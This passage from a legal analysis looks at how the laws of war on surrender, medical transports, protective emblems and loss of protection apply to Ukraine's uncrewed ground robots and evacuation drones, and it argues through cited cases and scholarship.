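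This shortcut works for avoiding collisions, but not for duties to help. A soldier with raised hands and a farmer waving at the robot both need room to pass, but only the soldier needs someone to tell the artillery to hold its fire. An unconscious man by the road may look much like a log to an obstacle detector, and a robot that simply steers around both will leave him without help.

Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a crew's failure to notice is not in itself an excuse. Wood explains that courts judge soldiers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry in a trench can hear screams that a pilot overhead cannot, so they have a greater duty to recognise who is out of the fight. A ground robot often moves slowly with a camera running, so its crew may have to recognise a surrender or a wound that a pilot could lawfully miss.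 A designer who fits a better camera or a microphone may therefore increase what the crew is legally required to recognise.

### Surrender to a robot

Soldiers who want to surrender must make that intention clear. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, find no definitive list of signals, though armies widely accept laying down weapons and raising hands. A soldier taken by surprise may raise their hands while still carrying a rifle. A white flag is less conclusive, because it traditionally signals a wish to negotiate. At Goose Green, in the 1982 Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what looked like a surrender under a white flag, and enemy fire killed them. One group of Argentine soldiers may have been surrendering while another was not.

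News reports since 2025 have described Russians surrendering to Ukrainian robots. None of the cases below shows a surrender to an unarmed ground robot.

The best-known case is an operation in the Kharkiv region that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced in July 2025. According to the brigade's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), flying drones and explosive robots struck Russian fortifications, and the survivors surrendered to avoid being blown up when another robot approached. Gwara Media adds that they wrote "We want to surrender" on a piece of paper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) instead reports that a robot fired a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and 17 soldiers came out. The robots were weapons in both accounts. Flying drones led the prisoners to Ukrainian troops after the surrender.

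Later cases also involved armed machines. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) called the case the first of its kind and the robot autonomous, based on a video from the manufacturer. But the Lowy Institute describes the robot, which carried a machine gun, as remotely piloted. Near Huliaipole, soldiers surrendered when they heard a machine gun, not knowing that a robot was firing it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that robots and the explosive carriers led to the captures in Operation Vivaldi, but hunger and thirst were probably a major cause.

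The closest precedent for surrender to an unarmed machine involves aerial drones. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline, waits there for a small drone and raises both hands. The operator acknowledges the surrender by moving the drone up and down, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's Defence Ministry had published a video of one such surrender by late 2022. An unplanned surrender to a cargo robot is still hypothetical, but somebody will probably attempt one, since Ukraine now runs tens of thousands of ground-robot missions a month.

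US Army officers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte argue in their Articles of War analysis that a captor does not need a weapon. They reason that if twenty soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic, they can also surrender to the operator of an unarmed drone. The opposing view is that nobody can surrender to an aircraft because its crew cannot take prisoners. US helicopter pilots in Iraq received legal advice to that effect and killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte instead ask whether accepting the surrender is feasible in the circumstances, which is the more sensible approach. Accepting a surrender is more feasible with ground robots, which can stop beside a soldier and even carry them. *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (Ukrainska Pravda, January 2026) reported that Ukrainian forces had already moved a captured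 Russian this way.

False surrenders have often made soldiers reluctant to take prisoners. Jasutis and colleagues recall that Iraqi fighters in 2003 pretended to surrender and then shot at US Marines, after which American soldiers became far quicker to fire on anyone who surrendered incorrectly. A false surrender to a robot puts its crew in less danger. Oleg Fedorishin, research director at the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, said in an interview relayed by Charter97 (2026) that if the surrendering soldier sets off a grenade, the worst result is the loss of some metal. A crew that can safely wait and look again has less excuse for treating an unclear gesture as a threat.

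A cargo crew has no gun, so it can help a surrendering soldier mainly by passing on information. If the crew sees a Russian soldier with raised hands and tells nobody, a Ukrainian drone pilot may kill that soldier two minutes later without knowing of the surrender. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte raise the similar problem of how an operator's unit can let other friendly forces know that soldiers taking a long route to captivity are no longer targets. Geneva Call's guidelines advise crews to use their machines, where feasible, to transmit instructions for a safe surrender, but a robot with no loudspeaker, screen or signal light can do little more than stop.

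Self-driving makes this harder because a soldier might surrender to a robot that is following a stored route with nobody watching its video. The signal would reach nobody who could accept it, and no law requires an army to assign an observer to every cargo run. Software could detect raised hands and alert an operator, and Wood says that machines can already recognise such gestures reliably. But the Russians in Kharkiv held up a piece of paper, which a detector trained only on raised hands could have missed.

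### Uses of machines, not machines

Wood mainly argues that distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city. A bomb would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians. A small autonomous drone would shoot the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The bomb cannot tell soldiers from civilians, yet lawyers accept that dropping it may be lawful. Wood concludes that the drone's errors do not make it unlawful either, and that a commander with both available would have to choose the drone.

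Wood's conclusion goes slightly too far for weapons. Article 51 also bans means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so a sufficiently crude weapon can fail the test of distinction before anyone uses it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes this as a limit on design as well as use. But a robot that only carries cargo is not a means of attack, so the conclusion holds for it almost without exception. Nobody can certify a cargo robot as compliant with distinction. An engineer can only state what it does reliably, such as detecting people in daylight at 30 metres. The army must then keep it off village streets at night unless someone is steering it.

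Wood holds that once people deploy a machine, it only executes a process, so any breach must be traceable to a human choice. This argument fits prohibitions better than duties to help. In an attack, people usually make the important choice before launch. But a cargo robot may come across someone surrendering or a wounded man by the road hours after it has left, and its crew could not have known whom it would meet. The robot's design then determines whether anyone learns of the encounter in time to act.

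### Requirements for a designer

Some of these requirements are rules that an inspector could check in a workshop, but others contain a standard that the designer can only equip the crew to meet. Bruun and colleagues report wide agreement that people may rely on autonomous functions to help them comply with IHL, but only within limits, partly because some judgments depend on context and do not translate into technical indicators.

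| Requirement | Basis | Rule or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Carry no United Nations or neutral markings, and remove enemy markings from captured machines | Articles 38 and 39 | Rule; a blanket ban on enemy markings is slightly stricter than the law |
| Never show a flag of truce or broadcast an offer of surrender as a trick | Articles 37 and 38 | Rule |
| Do not make a military robot look like a civilian vehicle | Constant care, Article 57(1) | Standard, and the law is disputed |
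| Put a uniform or distinctive sign on a human-shaped robot | Proposal by Henderson and colleagues | Would be a rule, but is not yet law |
| Record a person of uncertain status as a civilian in any data sent to other units | Article 50(1) | Rule, triggered by a standard: "doubt" |
| Call an operator when someone nearby may be surrendering or wounded | Article 41 | Standard: who "should be recognized" |
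| Give the operator a way to report a surrender to every unit that could fire | Article 41 | The ban on attack is a rule; how fast the report must travel is a standard |
| Let the operator acknowledge a surrender and give directions | Geneva Call guidelines | Standard: "where feasible" |

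## What makes a machine medical

The enemy may usually attack an army's robots, even those that only carry water. The law specifically protects medical transports, but a robot does not become one just by carrying a wounded soldier. The soldier is protected on any vehicle, while the vehicle itself is protected only if it meets the definition of a medical transport.

### The definition

That definition is in Article 8 of Additional Protocol I, whose official text the ICRC reproduces in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). A medical transport can be any means of transportation, military or civilian. A party to the conflict must have assigned it "exclusively to medical transportation", permanently or temporarily, and a competent authority of that party must control it.

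Medical transportation means moving the wounded, sick or shipwrecked, medical or religious personnel, or medical equipment and supplies. A robot carrying only bandages can therefore qualify, as can one carrying a patient. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a rescue near Dobropillia in autumn 2026 that involved both kinds of load. A drone flew blood to a wounded soldier, who needed more than a litre before a ground robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground. Both trips were medical transportation, though medical aircraft are also subject to special rules.

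Article 35 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, an older and shorter provision, protects "transports of wounded and sick or of medical equipment" in the same way as mobile medical units (Centre for International Law, *1949 Geneva Convention I*, 1949). It does not contain the word "exclusively", although the next article, on aircraft, does. A lawyer for a state outside the Protocol, such as the United States, might therefore argue that a cargo robot gains protection as soon as soldiers load a casualty onto it. That reading would also protect an ammunition truck with one wounded man in the back, which no opposing army would accept. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, writes that lawyers generally accept the Protocol's definition as customary law. If so, exclusive assignment matters for the United States too.

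Article 35 also allows an enemy who captures a medical vehicle to use it like any other captured vehicle, provided that they look after the wounded inside. But under Article 33, the captor must reserve the material of mobile medical units for the care of the wounded. A Russian unit that captured a Ukrainian evacuation robot could therefore use it to haul ammunition if the robot counts as a vehicle, but not if it counts as a medical unit's equipment. A robot that drives patients 14 kilometres is surely a vehicle, while a motorised stretcher that never leaves the field hospital is closer to equipment.

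### Nobody on board

The definition covers "any means of transportation" and does not mention a driver, a medic or a crew, although the drafters probably had in mind an ambulance with a driver. The presence of a medic cannot be an unwritten condition either, because a vehicle carrying only medical supplies, which need no treatment on the way, also qualifies.

*An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, a 2026 essay by Rego in a bioethics journal, reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Rego observes that the Geneva Conventions do not address drones, a term the essay uses for ground robots as well as aircraft. Drones act, as medics do, but they have no will of their own, and granting them human dignity would seem inappropriate. Rego therefore thinks they are better compared to medical material or vehicles. The essay relies on the 1949 Conventions and does not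 use the Protocol's definition, which would have supported the same conclusion more directly.

The requirement of control is harder to apply to a robot. Gillard explains that the competent authority must exercise control when it assigns the vehicle and throughout its operation, so that nobody uses it for improper purposes. Control in this sense seems closer to supervision than to steering. An ambulance remains under the control of the army's medical service when its driver is out of radio contact. A robot that drives itself home after losing its link should also count as under that service's control, as long as the service set the task and nobody else can change it.

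A dispatch program could cause more trouble than a lost link if it switched robots between carrying casualties and carrying ammunition according to whichever request ranked higher, without an officer approving the switch. It would be hard to say which authority had assigned a robot to medical work, or who was making sure that it kept doing it. The treaties do not specify who the competent authority is. For military vehicles, Gillard takes it to be the relevant branch of the armed forces, but she found no examples of how such authorities had supervised medical transports during a conflict.

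### One robot, two jobs

Exclusive assignment is the condition Ukraine's robots are least likely to meet. In November 2026 the National Guard received a car-sized robot that can carry either 1.5 tons of cargo or three wounded soldiers, according to *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026).

The robot's medical status depends on the work an authority has assigned to it, so it can qualify even though it can also carry other cargo, just as an ordinary lorry can serve as an ambulance. If the regiment gave the robot to its medics indefinitely, and they used it only for patients and medical supplies, it would be a permanent medical transport. Rego would go further and have medical drones built so that they can only aid and rescue. That might reassure the enemy, but the treaties do not require it. It would also be difficult to do with this robot, because a flat cargo bed that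 holds three stretchers could probably hold a crate of shells too.

If the robot carries shells forward and brings casualties back, it is a lawful target on the way out. Its status on the way back depends on the rule for temporary assignment, which covers transports devoted exclusively to medical purposes "for limited periods during the whole of such periods". The Protocol sets no minimum length for a period, so a single return leg can qualify.

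The conditions are strict, however. A competent authority has to assign the robot to medical transport; soldiers at the trench can't do so just by finding room for a stretcher. The robot may not carry anything else, such as a damaged machine gun going back for repair or a healthy soldier going on leave, or do other jobs along the way. The LOKO, a robot described in *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg* (Vivdych, 2026), can tow broken robots back for repair. If its operator stopped to hitch up a broken supply robot while a casualty was on board, the trip would no longer be exclusively medical.

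Such short assignments can still be "exclusive", because the drafters expressly allowed temporary assignment and set no minimum period. They do create a serious practical problem, since a Russian drone pilot who watched the robot deliver shells at noon has no reason to think that it became an ambulance at one o'clock. Gillard warns that when an institution's medical vehicles are regularly used to move weapons or able-bodied fighters, the other side is likely to lose trust in the whole fleet. An army that changed its robots' status twice a day would risk the same loss of trust, even if it followed the rule perfectly.

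A rescue in September 2026 comes closer to what the drafters had in mind. After a Russian drone hit a house, Ukraine's K-2 brigade sent a robot that usually hauls ammunition to bring out the wounded civilians. Mukhina (2026), in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*, reports that soldiers walked the entire route with it. The passengers qualify because the Protocol's definition of the wounded includes civilians. An empty outward trip would not disqualify the robot, since an ambulance is still an ambulance on its way to a patient. The remaining question is who assigned the robot. K-2 is a drone brigade, not a medical service, but the Protocol requires only a competent authority. An order from the brigade's commander would probably be enough, but a decision by the robot's crew alone would not.

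### The person at the controls

Both armies in Ukraine try to capture or kill drone operators. Rego cites an estimate that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of injuries on both sides, which would make their operators the deadliest individuals in the war. An operator evacuating a casualty remotely may work from a similar dugout and look at a similar screen. That person has one of three legal positions under the First Geneva Convention.

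| Status | Who qualifies | When the enemy must spare them | After capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent medical staff, Article 24 | People who do only medical work | In all circumstances | Not prisoners of war; the captor may keep them only while prisoners need their care |
| Auxiliary staff, Article 25 | Soldiers specially trained as orderlies, nurses or stretcher-bearers, for use when needed | If they are doing that work when they meet the enemy | Prisoners of war, who do medical work where there is a need |
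| Ordinary soldier | Everyone else in the armed forces, apart from chaplains | Only when hors de combat | Prisoners of war |

Rego compares the operator of a medical drone to a stretcher-bearer under Article 25. The comparison is natural, but Article 25 requires special training for the medical role, and a course in steering robots may not count. The article also protects operators only while they are doing medical work. An operator who brings in a casualty and sends out ammunition half an hour later is a lawful target during the second trip, and nobody watching the dugout from above could tell which trip was under way.

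The Protocol's definition of medical personnel fits the operator better. It includes people assigned exclusively to the "operation or administration of medical transports" and does not require them to be inside the vehicle. Someone who steers only medical robots therefore qualifies without having to be classed as a stretcher-bearer, but someone who simultaneously steers one robot carrying a casualty and another carrying mines does not.

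Rego proposes that medical units have their own drone operators, who would do no reconnaissance and destroy nothing, because operating medical drones and combat drones takes nearly the same skills. A sniper would need retraining to become a good stretcher-bearer, but a pilot of explosive drones could start steering an evacuation robot immediately. The enemy therefore has no reason to assume that an operator is harmless unless the army keeps the roles separate. Reconnaissance is the hardest part to exclude, since even a robot on a purely medical trip films the battlefield. The robot could lose its protection if the footage is passed to the artillery.

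One objection is that using separate operators and robots for medical work would be inefficient. Auto24, a Ukrainian motoring site, reported in 2026 that the National Guard's ground robots had moved almost 1,500 tonnes of cargo that year and evacuated just over a hundred wounded. With so few evacuations, a dedicated medical team might spend most of its time waiting. Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, also puts Ukraine's shortage of armoured medical evacuation vehicles at 80 percent. A unit that lacks an ambulance will send whatever robot is nearest.

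Rego replies that an army may choose efficiency but should then go without special protection. This is about right as a statement of the law, but it will not persuade a commander who expects the enemy to fire on medical operators anyway, because that commander would give up flexibility and get nothing in return. Rego does not discuss a possible compromise. The Protocol allows people as well as vehicles to be assigned temporarily, so a brigade could put one operator and one robot on medical duty for a week, with no other tasks, and then return both to supply work.

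### What the emblem does

The distinctive emblem is a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white ground. It shows the enemy that a person or object is protected, but it does not create the protection. Gillard states explicitly that protection comes from IHL itself and that nobody has to display the emblem. Rego, by contrast, treats marking as a condition of protection and writes that unmarked medical drones risk "rightful destruction". Article 39 of the First Convention partly supports Rego, because it provides that the emblem "shall be displayed" on all equipment of the medical service. But the military authority directs the display, and the article does not make protection depend on it.

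Gillard's reading is better. An unmarked evacuation robot that meets the definition is still a medical transport, but its protection may do little good if it looks exactly like a supply robot. A pilot who attacks it may have made an honest mistake, which would be much harder to believe if the robot had a large red cross on its roof.

Conversely, a red cross does not protect a robot that carries ammunition. Even a genuine medical transport needs separate authorisation to display the emblem. A robot temporarily assigned to medical work may display it only during that assignment, so permanent paint is unsuitable for any machine that also hauls cargo. A removable panel would solve the legal problem, but because the robot has no crew, a soldier at the forward position would have to come out and fit it before the return leg.

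### Emblems for machines

A painted cross works only if a person or a sensor can see it. The version of Annex I to the Protocol in force since 1994 already provides for light, radio and electronic signals as well as flags and markings. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) want to go further. They are concerned about weapons launched from so far away that no operator sees the target, and about sensors that detect heat or radar echoes but not paint. They show a photograph of two British armoured vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics, that are almost identical apart from small emblems. Most of the team work at the German armed forces' university and staff college in Hamburg, and the German defence ministry funded the research.

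In their solution, a field hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon picks up the signal and checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered at that position and the code is authentic. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and breaks off the attack when the tag responds.

This does not work for an evacuation robot, which has no fixed position to register. A long-range transmitter would also reveal the robot's position to the enemy. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend visual markings or short-range radio tags for mobile units. A tag would suit temporary assignment, because an operator could switch it on for the return leg without sending anyone out with a panel. But it would only help if the attacking drone had a reader, which would require an international agreement to fit readers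 to new weapons and refit or retire old ones.

They also suggest the opposite approach, tagging all handheld weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Applied to robots, this rule could protect lawful targets, such as an unarmed robot bringing shells to an artillery battery.

Hinck and colleagues would authenticate the emblem with digital certificates like those that let a browser check a website's identity. A trusted authority signs each certificate and can later revoke it, or revoke every certificate held by a party that cheats. They considered a blockchain, a shared database that no single body controls, but preferred a central, neutral authority and suggested the ICRC. A minor obstacle is that a certificate usually takes up one or two kilobytes and a passive radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to compress it. For a temporary medical robot, the authority could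 issue a certificate that expires when the assignment does. Revocation is less reliable than expiry, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive notice that a certificate is no longer valid.

A certificate shows who issued the emblem, but not what the robot is carrying. An army could obtain a valid one for an evacuation robot and then load the robot with mines. Armies would be more tempted to misuse a digital emblem than a painted one, because a false signal could stop an autonomous weapon in mid-attack with no human involved. Even if a human had to confirm, the delay would give the target time to shoot the weapon down. Misuse would also be hard to document, because a radio signal doesn't appear in photographs and a drone may never report that it spared something. The attacker could also abuse the system by programming weapons to ignore the emblem, jamming it, or using it to track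 medical units.

The ICRC is working on a different idea, also called a digital emblem. Gillard describes it as an initiative to examine whether marking the digital infrastructure of medical facilities is technically feasible. The emblem would identify a hospital's computers to someone conducting a cyber operation, not a robot to a drone. The certificates that Hinck and colleagues propose would suit this purpose at least as well, since they already authenticate websites. The possible abuses are similar. An army could hide targeting software on a server that bears the emblem, and a criminal could use the emblem to find hospitals to extort.

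A digital emblem could still matter for robots, because evacuation depends on computers that receive requests and dispatch the machines. But a server that also schedules ammunition runs probably could not bear the emblem, because it handles both kinds of request at once, whereas a robot can be medical for three hours and then go back to hauling shells.

### Attacks on evacuation robots

Russian forces are attacking Ukraine's evacuation robots with small drones and artillery. In August, *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that the machines had come under intense fire. Its title suggests that a single evacuation can take four robots, which would cost about $136,000 at the price Rego quotes of roughly $34,000 per casualty evacuation robot. Supply robots are under attack too, and in November Vivdych described Russian drone units as hunting them.

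These reports do not establish that every strike on an evacuation robot was unlawful. A pilot who knowingly attacks a robot on exclusively medical duty plainly breaks the law. A robot that has just delivered ammunition and has no medical assignment is an unprotected vehicle carrying protected people, and the attacker must still take the wounded into account. From the air, the two robots may look the same, especially if the casualty is under a cover.

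Armies have reasons not to mark medical robots with the emblem, though marking them would seem to be the answer. Gillard writes that a bright emblem can reveal the position of a camouflaged unit at the front, and that in several recent conflicts armed forces and medical organisations feared it was attracting fire. After a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff in Afghanistan, Danish forces recommended that medical personnel not display the emblem, judging that they and their patients would be safer without it.

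Many of Ukraine's robots haul cargo on most days, and they are not allowed to display a red cross while doing so. As long as units use the same machines to carry shells and evacuate casualties, most evacuation robots will look like supply robots, and Russian pilots will have little basis for telling them apart.

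## How a medical machine loses its protection

A robot that qualifies as a medical transport can lose its protection if its own side misuses it. Under Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention, a medical unit loses protection only if someone uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties, and only after its side ignores a warning from the enemy. Article 35 gives medical vehicles the same protection, so this test also applies to an evacuation robot. Drones that lift casualties fall under stricter rules for medical aircraft.

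### Acts harmful to the enemy

The treaties do not define an "act harmful to the enemy". Gillard interprets the term to cover any military use of a medical vehicle, such as firing from it, moving ammunition or able-bodied soldiers, or observing the enemy.

Lawyers disagree about whether the harm must be intentional. Mull (2017), in *A Critique of the ICRC’s Updated Commentary to the First Geneva Convention*, argues that the act must be purposeful and must itself harm the enemy's ability to conduct military operations. Gillard also includes conduct that interferes with those operations unintentionally. Suppose a software update makes an evacuation robot upload its video to a server that artillery planners use. This may be a harmful act on Gillard's view, but on Mull's it can be one only if somebody intends it. Gillard's reading suits machines better, because the enemy suffers the same harm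 whether or not anyone intended it, and the warning gives the robot's army a chance to fix the fault.

A medical machine does not lose its protection for harm to the enemy that is incidental to its medical work. If a robot carrying a casualty breaks down on a bridge and holds up enemy tanks, it is still protected. It loses that protection if its operator parked it there to block them.

*Article 22* (ICRC, 1949) lists conditions that do not deprive a medical unit of its protection. The unit's personnel may carry arms and use them to defend themselves or their patients. Sentries or an escort may protect the unit if it has no armed orderlies. The unit may hold small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded and not yet handed in. It may also treat civilians.

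The enemy's warning must describe the misuse in enough detail for someone to investigate it and, where appropriate, set a reasonable deadline for ending it. If a crew is using an ambulance to carry out an attack, the deadline may be almost immediate. If the ambulance is carrying weapons alongside the wounded, Gillard thinks the enemy should let it finish its journey. An urgent warning goes to the staff on the vehicle, but an evacuation robot has no staff on board, so a soldier who shouts at it will reach someone only if it has a microphone and its operator is listening.

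Designers should not rely on getting a warning. Gillard found no reports of warnings before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar, and some military manuals waive the duty to warn for troops returning fire.

A medical robot that loses its special protection becomes an ordinary object, which the enemy may attack only if it is also a military objective. Gillard gives the example of fighters who tap a hospital's electricity for tunnels underneath it. This harms their enemy but probably does not make the hospital's wiring a military objective. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015) also says that the enemy may sometimes have to respond by means short of attack, such as seizure, but that such cases are rare. Any patients on the robot keep their own protection.

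### What the camera sees

A robot that steers by camera films whatever is ahead of it, including enemy trenches and vehicles when it is near the front. For Gillard, using a medical vehicle to gather tactical intelligence and convey it to a party to the conflict is a harmful act. The ICRC similarly refers to the "collection and transmission of information of military value". Both descriptions require the information to be passed on, so a ground robot does not lose its protection just because it films a tank, just as an ambulance does not lose its protection because its driver sees one.

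A remotely steered robot transmits all the time, usually to a soldier. If transmitting alone ended its protection, hardly any army could operate a medical robot remotely. The better view is that live video remains part of the robot's humanitarian work while the operator uses it to move patients. If the video shows an enemy tank, steering around it is part of the evacuation, and so is telling the next evacuation robot's operator to avoid that road. Telling a mortar crew where the tank is would be passing on intelligence, whether the operator forwards the video or just mentions the tank over the radio.

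An army can also share a medical robot's video without anyone deciding to spy. It might show the video from all its robots on one headquarters screen, with medical dispatchers and artillery planners in the same room. Once the planners use the medical robot's video, the enemy has a good case that the robot is collecting intelligence.

Storing the video is less of a problem if only the medical service can open it. Engineers need recordings to find out why a robot drove into a ditch, and they may want to train its navigation software on them. Keeping the video becomes intelligence work if staff officers search the archive for trench positions. The case is harder if a contractor uses old footage to train attack drones to recognise Russian vehicles. A picture of a tank taken last spring does not show where any tank is today, so this may not be intelligence in the ordinary sense. But it improves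 a weapon and would give Russian soldiers a reason to regard every medical robot as a data collector. An army should keep medical footage out of such training even if the law allows it.

### Ammunition on the outward trip

A robot that carries shells without a medical assignment has no special protection to lose, so the enemy does not have to give the warning described in Article 21. Forfeiture becomes an issue when someone adds ammunition to a robot already on medical duty. This is tempting because the robot would otherwise travel to the casualty empty.

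An army that secretly puts shells on a medical robot is entitled to a warning, while an army that openly uses the robot for supply is not. This looks odd, but the warning mainly protects patients, who did not choose the cargo.

On the return trip, the casualty's rifle may be on board. Article 22 allows small arms taken from the wounded, but many forward positions have no medic to take them. Strapping the rifle down out of the casualty's reach is close enough to what the article describes. Leaving it in the casualty's hands is riskier, because a person legally counts as wounded only while refraining from hostile acts. A soldier who fires from the stretcher gives up that status and turns the robot into a firing position.

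### The case for arming evacuation robots

Medics may carry light weapons, so why not the robots that do some of their work? Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, argues that evacuation robots should have small arms. Retter, a lawyer who works for the Scottish Government, assumes that the robot itself would decide when to shoot. The argument has four premises:

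1. Medics may use light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing protection, because some enemies attack them despite the law.
2. The duty to protect the wounded includes coming to their defence, as well as refraining from harming them.
3. A disabled robot cannot fetch the next casualty. The law already protects medics between patients and ambulances with nobody in them, so care that a robot could give in the future is a reason to let it defend itself.
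4. A robot can wait until someone fires on it. It has no fear of death and can withstand more fire than a person, so it can try warnings and non-lethal measures before shooting.

Medics may shoot back because nobody can expect them to let themselves be killed, but a robot has no life to defend. Retter accepts this and relies on the needs of future patients instead. Protecting future patients is a good reason to forbid attacks on an empty medical robot, but a much weaker reason to let the robot kill somebody. The wording of Article 22 does not support letting it kill either, because it refers to armed personnel.

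The case is much stronger when a patient is on board, but then the robot cannot safely wait to fire, because the first shots may hit the patient. Retter suggests that the robot could place itself between the patient and the gunfire, but this works only before the patient is on board. So the robot can safely hold its fire when it is empty, when it has the least reason to shoot. Robots near Kupiansk do not last long, which also casts doubt on how much fire these machines can take. Mines and small drones destroy them there, and a rifle is of limited use against either.

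Defence also has a narrow legal meaning. Retter explains that it covers only unlawful violence against medical staff or their patients. It does not allow them to resist capture, an enemy advance or an inspection. The robot is therefore not always allowed to shoot back when it comes under fire, since the enemy may be aiming at a gun position nearby. A soldier running towards the robot may want to capture it, which the law permits. Noise and poor visibility make such judgments harder, and the robot might mistake a shouted order to stop for a threat.

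The robot could lose its protection through a mistake. Shooting at soldiers who have come to inspect it would be a harmful act, and Retter concedes that the robot would then be worse off than if it had been unarmed. The mistake could also do wider damage than a medic's, because every robot running the same software might repeat it.

Another objection is that an armed medical robot might have to defend a wounded prisoner against its own army. Retter correctly replies that human medics have the same duty, but few armies are likely to buy a machine that may shoot at their own soldiers.

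Retter concludes that, until the technology works reliably, armies should keep using people or unarmed robots, and that nobody should deploy an armed robot unless someone has accepted responsibility for its mistakes in advance. The argument is stronger for a weapon that a human operator controls and fires only to save a patient on board. Even then, it is unclear whether Article 22 covers a gun mounted on a robot whose operator is several kilometres away.

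In a similar debate over the US Army's medical helicopters, some critics want to replace the red crosses with machine guns. Robert Callahan, an army pilot who has flown medical evacuations, opposes this in War on the Rocks' *For Humanity’s Sake, Keep Red Crosses on Medevac Helicopters*. He argues that two machine guns would add little firepower, and that if a landing zone is too dangerous, the helicopter needs a gunship escort. The guns would also add weight and take up space, so some layouts would carry one fewer stretcher patient, and they would occupy crew members who could be helping the paramedic.

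An uncrewed robot has no crew whose help could be lost, but weight and space matter even more on a small machine. The case for an escort also applies. Article 22 allows a medical unit to have an escort when it has no armed orderlies, and a robot with nobody on board plainly has none. The enemy may attack the escort, but the medical robot keeps its protection.

### The stricter rules for aircraft

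The 1949 Convention protected medical aircraft only when they flew at heights and times and on routes that both sides had agreed on. Articles 24 to 31 of Additional Protocol I relaxed this requirement, depending on who controls the ground below.

| Where the aircraft flies | Agreement with the enemy | Searching for the wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Over land that its own side controls, away from the contact zone | Not needed, though notifying the enemy is safer within range of its air defences | Allowed |
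| Over its own side's part of the contact zone, or where control is unclear | Needed for full protection; without it the aircraft flies at its own risk, but the enemy must respect it once it recognises it | Only if the enemy agrees |
| Over land that the enemy controls | Required, with limited safeguards for emergencies and navigational errors | Only if the enemy agrees |

The contact zone is the area where opposing forward troops meet, especially where they are exposed to direct fire from the ground. The drafters did not have in mind small drones that search for and attack vehicles many kilometres behind the front, so it is unclear how far back the zone now extends.

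A side that wants an agreement must tell the enemy how many aircraft it will send, where they will fly and how to identify them. The enemy must reply as rapidly as possible by agreeing, refusing or proposing an alternative. Callahan describes a comparable system for ambulances in the West Bank in the early 2000s. The Palestine Red Crescent passed each request to the ICRC, which passed it to the Israeli army, and the local commander's answer came back the same way. The system worked badly in 2002, had improved by 2004 and later broke down. Callahan thinks the ICRC could use a similar system to clear helicopter routes in a large war.

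Article 28 forbids using medical aircraft "to collect or transmit intelligence data", so collecting the data breaches the rule even if nobody passes it on. Medical aircraft also may not carry equipment intended for those purposes, although they may carry equipment meant solely for navigation, communication or identification. The same camera could therefore be lawful on a medical ground robot but unlawful on a medical drone.

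The same article limits weapons to small arms taken from the wounded and light individual weapons for the medical personnel on board. A drone has no personnel on board, so Retter's proposal cannot apply to medical drones unless the law changes.

Over enemy-held or disputed ground, the enemy may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection, and the aircraft must obey. The inspectors must work quickly. They may seize the aircraft if it is not a medical aircraft, has broken the limits in Article 28 or has flown without a required agreement. Otherwise they must let it continue.

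### The drone evacuation of October 2026

Ukrainian video released in October 2026 showed a large six-rotor drone carrying a wounded soldier out of the combat zone. Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, called it an apparent world first. Meduza's *Ukrainian commanders report first known aerial drone rescue of wounded soldier* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, identifies the soldier as 49-year-old Kostiantyn Vlasenko. A Russian drone strike had badly injured both his legs, and he had waited months for rescue. Russian drones had destroyed two ground robots sent to fetch him.

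The day before the flight, a drone dropped a harness and a phone with instructional videos. Vlasenko attached himself, and the drone carried him for 15 minutes at a height of 70 metres. Three small drones flew alongside to distract Russian drones, while Ukrainian drone crews and artillery struck what they had identified as Russian drone operators' positions. The manufacturer gives a flight of 62 kilometres and almost 75 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's 92nd Brigade Reports 62-Kilometer Drone Rescue of Wounded Soldier* (2026), but that may include more than the leg with Vlasenko on board.

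Whether the drone was a medical aircraft depends on its assignment. 24 Kanal's *Українські військові вперше евакуювали пораненого з фронту повітряним дроном* (2026) describes it as a converted bomber, and the manufacturer calls it a modular platform not built solely for medical transport. Neither fact rules out a temporary medical assignment. EconoTimes reports that an army corps took part, and an order from its command would surely have been enough to assign the drone to medical use. Without such an order, it was an ordinary military aircraft.

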